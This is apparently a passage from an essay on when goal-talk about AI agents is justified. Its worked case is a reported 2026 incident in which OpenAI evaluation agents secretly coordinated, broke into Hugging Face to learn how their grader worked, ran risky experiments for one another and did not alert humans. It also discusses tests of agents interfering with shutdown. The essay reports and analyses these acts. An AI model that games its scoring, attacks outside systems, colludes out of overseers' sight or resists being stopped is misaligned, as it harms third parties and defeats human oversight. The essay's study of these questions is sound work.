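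If the prompt gave the model the goal, the result can still matter to the argument about loss of control, which doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. But it isn't evidence that the model already had the goal. To test that, the investigator has to remove the goal from the prompt and run the same scenario again.

Another mistake is to use a score that any regular object would earn. If we treat a falling stone as choosing between up and down, it always takes the option that serves the goal "get lower" and scores a full bit. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any fully regular system gets the maximum score if its own behaviour can count as the goal. They therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. The solution is to choose an outcome outside the system and then change how the system's actions lead to it, as Kenton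 and colleagues do with the ice. The stone would fail this test, as would the dammed stream, which does not climb its bank to reach a lower valley.

The hardest problem is that a result may not hold in new settings. After teaching models to choose A, Mishra and colleagues retrained them on shuffled answers. Several recovered on mathematics, but in two of its three training runs, one small model still chose A on about 84% of questions in biology, logic and other subjects. That test had only 50 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, someone who had checked only the mathematics might have thought the habit was gone. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested, and found a weaker trend in some than in others.

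More data of the same kind can't remove this difficulty entirely. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and prove limits on how well anyone can predict its actions in new environments from its behaviour alone. Two agents may hold different beliefs about a situation that neither has met, and even a complete record of their past actions may not reveal the difference.

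An investigator can narrow the gap by testing the kinds of situations that worry her. If she fears that an agent will prevent people from stopping it, she will learn less from a thousand tests with toy blocks than from a few dozen in which a stop would disrupt its task. She can run these in a sealed environment, alongside controls in which a stop would not affect the task. If the agent interferes with the stop only when it would keep the agent from finishing, the goal of finishing the task explains its behaviour. If it interferes equally often in both cases, she should look for another explanation, such as a habit copied from stories about robots.

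## A worked case: the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, and California sued OpenAI over the attack. Writers have since disagreed about which verbs apply to the agents. Anyone investigating the attack afterwards has to work from records and cannot choose the conditions.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one experimental model. OpenAI had given each agent a hacking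 exercise, and many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program that scored their exercises worked, and less to steal answers. Their evidence is the reasoning that 100 agents wrote down as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, so the counts overlap. Getting at the scoring program or information about it was mentioned by 97 agents, solutions or records of other attempts by 89, and helping other agents by 21. The main reason was judged to be the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

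These figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart. They had used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

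### The quarrel over words

On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in which three secret AI "civilizations" rose and fell at OpenAI within three months. He named two of the agents Philip and Alexander. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading" the next day. In the same post Seth granted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he feared that describing the agents in human terms would draw attention away from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, and would lead some people to think that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby also objected to the account in *The New York Times*.

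Patel answered that he saw no value in avoiding words for intention and motivation "when a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts". He needs only the weaker claim in Goedecke's (2026) *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, that human terms predict behavior better. Goedecke argues that someone who thinks of the agents as broadly human-like would expect everything they did, including forming a hierarchy, persuading each other to take risks and sometimes refusing to cooperate, whereas someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each behavior. He adds that describing the agents in human terms implies nothing about consciousness, because we can say that Hamlet wants justice although Hamlet is only words on a page.

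Goedecke is explaining events that had already happened, which is easier than predicting them. The comparison with people would have led to some wrong predictions. The investigators noticed no agent that left the work to the others, and Patel remarks in *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, that none alerted a human. Among 1,200 people in the same position, one would expect a few to do each. The agents' behavior is easier to predict if one knows that nearly all of them were copies of one model and that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings.

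In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) argues for more attention to this kind of knowledge. He borrows Dennett's term "design stance" for predicting what a thing will do from what people designed it to do. His "radical intentionalists" are people in the AI industry who treat the intentional stance as the only explanation worth pursuing, which he thinks holds companies less responsible than they should be. He still often asks what a model is trying to do, and finds the question useful as long as one also asks where the trying came from. He also rejects a strict design stance that treats a language model as completely predictable.

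Salvaggio and Goedecke both use the intentional stance, and both hold OpenAI responsible. Goedecke says that if interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would have to prove the interns were mindless to blame the company. The two disagree about how much weight to give an agent's words as evidence. Goedecke would treat anything that talks and acts like a human being as at least somewhat human-like until we know more. Salvaggio thinks that readers of fluent language are tempted to invent a speaker, and that the intentional stance helps only while they resist taking a model's text as evidence of what it believes. Much of the evidence about the incident is text that agents wrote, so each of the following sentences also needs support from what the agents did.

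### "The agents wanted to learn how they were scored"

A student who wants to know how an examiner will mark her paper asks last year's candidates and looks for old marking schemes. She wants the information because she wants to pass, so she stops looking once she has it or once it can no longer help her. She may be anxious, but she would still want to know if she were calm. The sentence about the agents uses "wanted" in its proper proportional sense if something in them directed their search the way her wish directs hers.

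The philosopher Raphaël Millière took a middle position in the debate. He defended talk of goals where it yields testable claims about what a system would have done if things had been different.

The sentence about scoring is of this kind, and the agents' conduct supports it. Within hours they could produce answers that would have passed, but they kept working for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had got the answers. If they had simply had a habit of submitting correct answers, they would have finished on the first evening.

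If the sentence is true, agents like these will look for information about scoring wherever they expect to find it, even on another company's servers, and will lose interest in places that seem to have none. One of the main coordinating agents seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding nothing useful there, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of time.

An investigator could try to refute the sentence by building a sealed imitation of the situation and telling half the agents exactly how the scoring works. If the informed agents attacked the imitation platform as often as the others, they would not be doing it to learn how they were scored. They might be after solutions, or they might be following the crowd. Following the crowd is a serious rival explanation, because over 90% of the agents that were already communicating when the attack began soon joined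 it, and many had no clear idea how it would help them. An agent that joins because others have joined may still write down some other sensible reason. Because the main model is no longer in use, the experiment would have to use a different one, and its result would be only indirect evidence about what happened in July.

The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo, objected that "the model did not want to escape" and said readers should look instead at the race between AI laboratories. He may well be right about escape, which is not among the reasons the investigators list. The race may also explain why OpenAI's precautions were weak. But a search for information about scoring explains why the agents went to Hugging Face in particular, which the race does not.

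*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) makes a more philosophical objection. It argues that pursuing a goal in the real world includes being able to step back when things keep going wrong and ask whether the plan still makes sense. It says language models cannot do this and are only "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the earlier text has begun. The incident fits this description in one respect, since many agents worked out that their exercise was impossible but kept trying to pass it.

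But some agents did question what they were doing. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Archer could reply that refusing on principle is also a familiar plot, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against his view. His requirement also seems to fit Aquinas's rational will better than it fits pursuit, since a hound pursues a stag without asking whether the hunt is worthwhile. Archer agrees that these systems pose risks, so he and a defender of the sentence can expect the same behaviour while disagreeing about whether to call it pursuing a goal.

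A plainer version would be "Most of the agents that joined took steps that seemed likely, given the information they had, to reveal how the test was scored." *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), published before the attack, goes further and recommends describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and assigning agency only to people. "OpenAI ran software that broke into Hugging Face" follows this advice and is true, but it leaves out the most useful thing the original sentence suggests, that a clear statement of the scoring rules might have prevented the attack.

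### "Some agents sacrificed themselves"

Patel compares the agents with soldiers surrounded by an enemy. A few volunteers try to escape along one route, and if the others hear gunfire, they know that the enemy is watching it. This is a sacrifice because the volunteers give up something they could have kept, for the sake of the others. A soldier who wandered onto the same route by mistake would give his comrades the same information, but he would not be sacrificing himself.

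The agents risked their chance of passing. Some tried experiments that could ruin their own exercise but would give the other agents information about the scoring. One agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a character's permanent death. Here it meant that the agent would have no way to recover its exercise. Since an agent's run ends anyway when it hands in its work, "themselves" is a metaphor. "Sacrificed" could still apply in a proper sense to the chance of passing, if the agent had a chance to lose and gave it up for the others.

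Many of the volunteers thought they had very little to lose because they believed the scoring program would fail them whatever they did. A recruiter used this as an argument, telling one agent that the experiment would not lower its score. Another agent, which had plenty of time left, agreed after writing that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

The agent that had first proposed one series of these experiments backed out of its own experiment because it estimated that the risk to its task was greater than the likely benefit. Cotra tells Patel that it "chickened out", which suggests fear, but the reasoning she quotes contains only estimates of risk. A different agent asked for two more hours before going ahead, and wrote of an "emotional check" and its "gut". In a person, those words would express reluctance. The request for a delay is better evidence than those words that something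 in the agent inclined it against going ahead, though it doesn't show that the agent felt anything.

Cotra thinks the agents would accept a loss if it brought the others a large benefit, but not a small one. An investigator could test this by telling some agents that they will probably pass and others that they have already failed, then asking for volunteers for an experiment and varying how many other agents it would help. If only the agents that had been told they had failed volunteered, the claim of sacrifice would be false. If agents with good prospects also volunteered, and did so more often when more of the others stood to gain, the claim would be true in the proportional sense. The investigator would also have to check whether agents volunteered without being told to, because one agent reasoned that it should obey the collective, and obedience is a different motive from concern for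 others.

It is also unclear who was making the sacrifice. Patel says that so many copies with nearly the same instructions are "like one guy, really". If he is right, ending one agent's run is more like a chess player's sacrifice of a pawn, in which only the player gives something up. He also suggests that earlier training may have rewarded agents jointly, so an agent that helped the others might have been pursuing its own success. The agent that backed out counts against treating them all as one, since it put its own task before the group's experiment.

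Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, finds in the agents "a kind of selflessness" that makes them frightening opponents. The motive hardly matters to that fear, because an opponent with nothing to lose can be just as dangerous as a selfless one. It matters more for preventing the next attack. If agents take such risks only when they believe they have already failed, developers can reduce the danger by removing impossible exercises and telling agents honestly where they stand. Those measures will achieve less if agents take the risks for the group's sake.

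Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, objects to both "sacrificed themselves" and "giddy with excitement", and would prefer something like the official report on an air crash. The agents' exclamations are poor evidence that they felt giddy, whereas "sacrificed" is a claim about costs and motives that an experiment could refute. Wijk and colleagues use the drier term "self-risking experiments", and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as their report, puts "sacrificial" in quotation marks. In a crash report the sentence might read: "Some agents took steps that were likely to make them fail their own exercise and that gave other agents information." Patel and Catalini could both accept this but would still disagree about "sacrifice", because Patel says that many agents knowingly made one, and Catalini denies that the agents wanted to.

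### "The agents formed a civilization"

Ancient Egypt is a clear case of a civilization. It had towns, farms, laws, writing and a religion, and it lasted for many generations, so people were born into it and learned its ways from their elders. Its members also wanted many different things, and most of what they did served no single project.

Patel chose the word "civilization" because more than a thousand agents set up a hierarchy and rules for working together in pursuit of shared goals. He says he would not hesitate to call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization. Cotra adds that the investigators could not tell at first how much of the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was play-acting, but they learned from fuller records that the projects behind it were real. The best evidence for Patel's view is that some of the work outlasted the agents that did it. Drawing on OpenAI's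 report, Cotra says that agents running on a different model later found and built on what the earlier ones had written.

Still, the word is a metaphor, because the agents lacked most of what it names. If we met Patel's aliens, we would assume that they also had food to find, young to raise and a past of their own, since we know of no other way for such organisation to arise. But we know that the agents came from training on human writing, which is full of hierarchies and committees, and then from training to complete tasks. Patel cites ant colonies as an example of closer cooperation than humans manage. Ants divide their labour, communicate and serve a common end, yet few people would call a colony a civilization. He could answer that ants inherit their system while the agents worked out theirs in a few days, but strangers fighting a flood can do that too.

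The word appeals partly because of the language the agents used. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) observes that because models communicate in English, the exchange looked "eerily like a bunch of people speaking to each other". If the agents had coordinated just as well by exchanging strings of numbers, Patel's readers might have thought of a computer network instead.

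A description can also understate what the agents did. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent swarm as a "prompt management strategy", in which a program splits a job into steps and sends each step to a model separately. This fits the swarms in popular coding tools, where somebody has designed the division of labour in advance. Newport later added a note warning that the description could give the wrong impression of the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, the agents divided the work among themselves, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.

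"Civilization" suggests that the agents would have kept living together after solving the scoring problem, with new projects and perhaps rival factions, while "cheating ring" suggests that they would have handed in their work and stopped. An investigator could test this by telling a similar group, in a sealed environment, that every member has passed, and leaving the agents running. If they stopped communicating, or only tidied up, there would be little support for calling them a civilization. If they kept up their rules and found new purposes for them, Patel's word would be much better supported than it is now.

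Millière defended talk of goals but rejected the grander metaphors, and comparing "wanted" with "civilization" supports his view. Saying that the agents wanted to learn how they were scored helps a reader work out what might have stopped them. If they are called a civilization, the reader learns that they were numerous and organised, but may also picture a people whom OpenAI wiped out. Seth's worry about legal rights applies most strongly to this metaphor, because the fall of a civilization is a tragedy for those who live in it, and nothing in the evidence shows that the end of these runs was bad for the agents.

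A plainer sentence would be "More than a thousand agents divided up the work of cheating on a test, and later agents used what they left behind." Seth could accept that as a description of the behaviour and still want the next sentence to be about OpenAI's precautions. Patel could accept it too, but would probably say it understates what happened.
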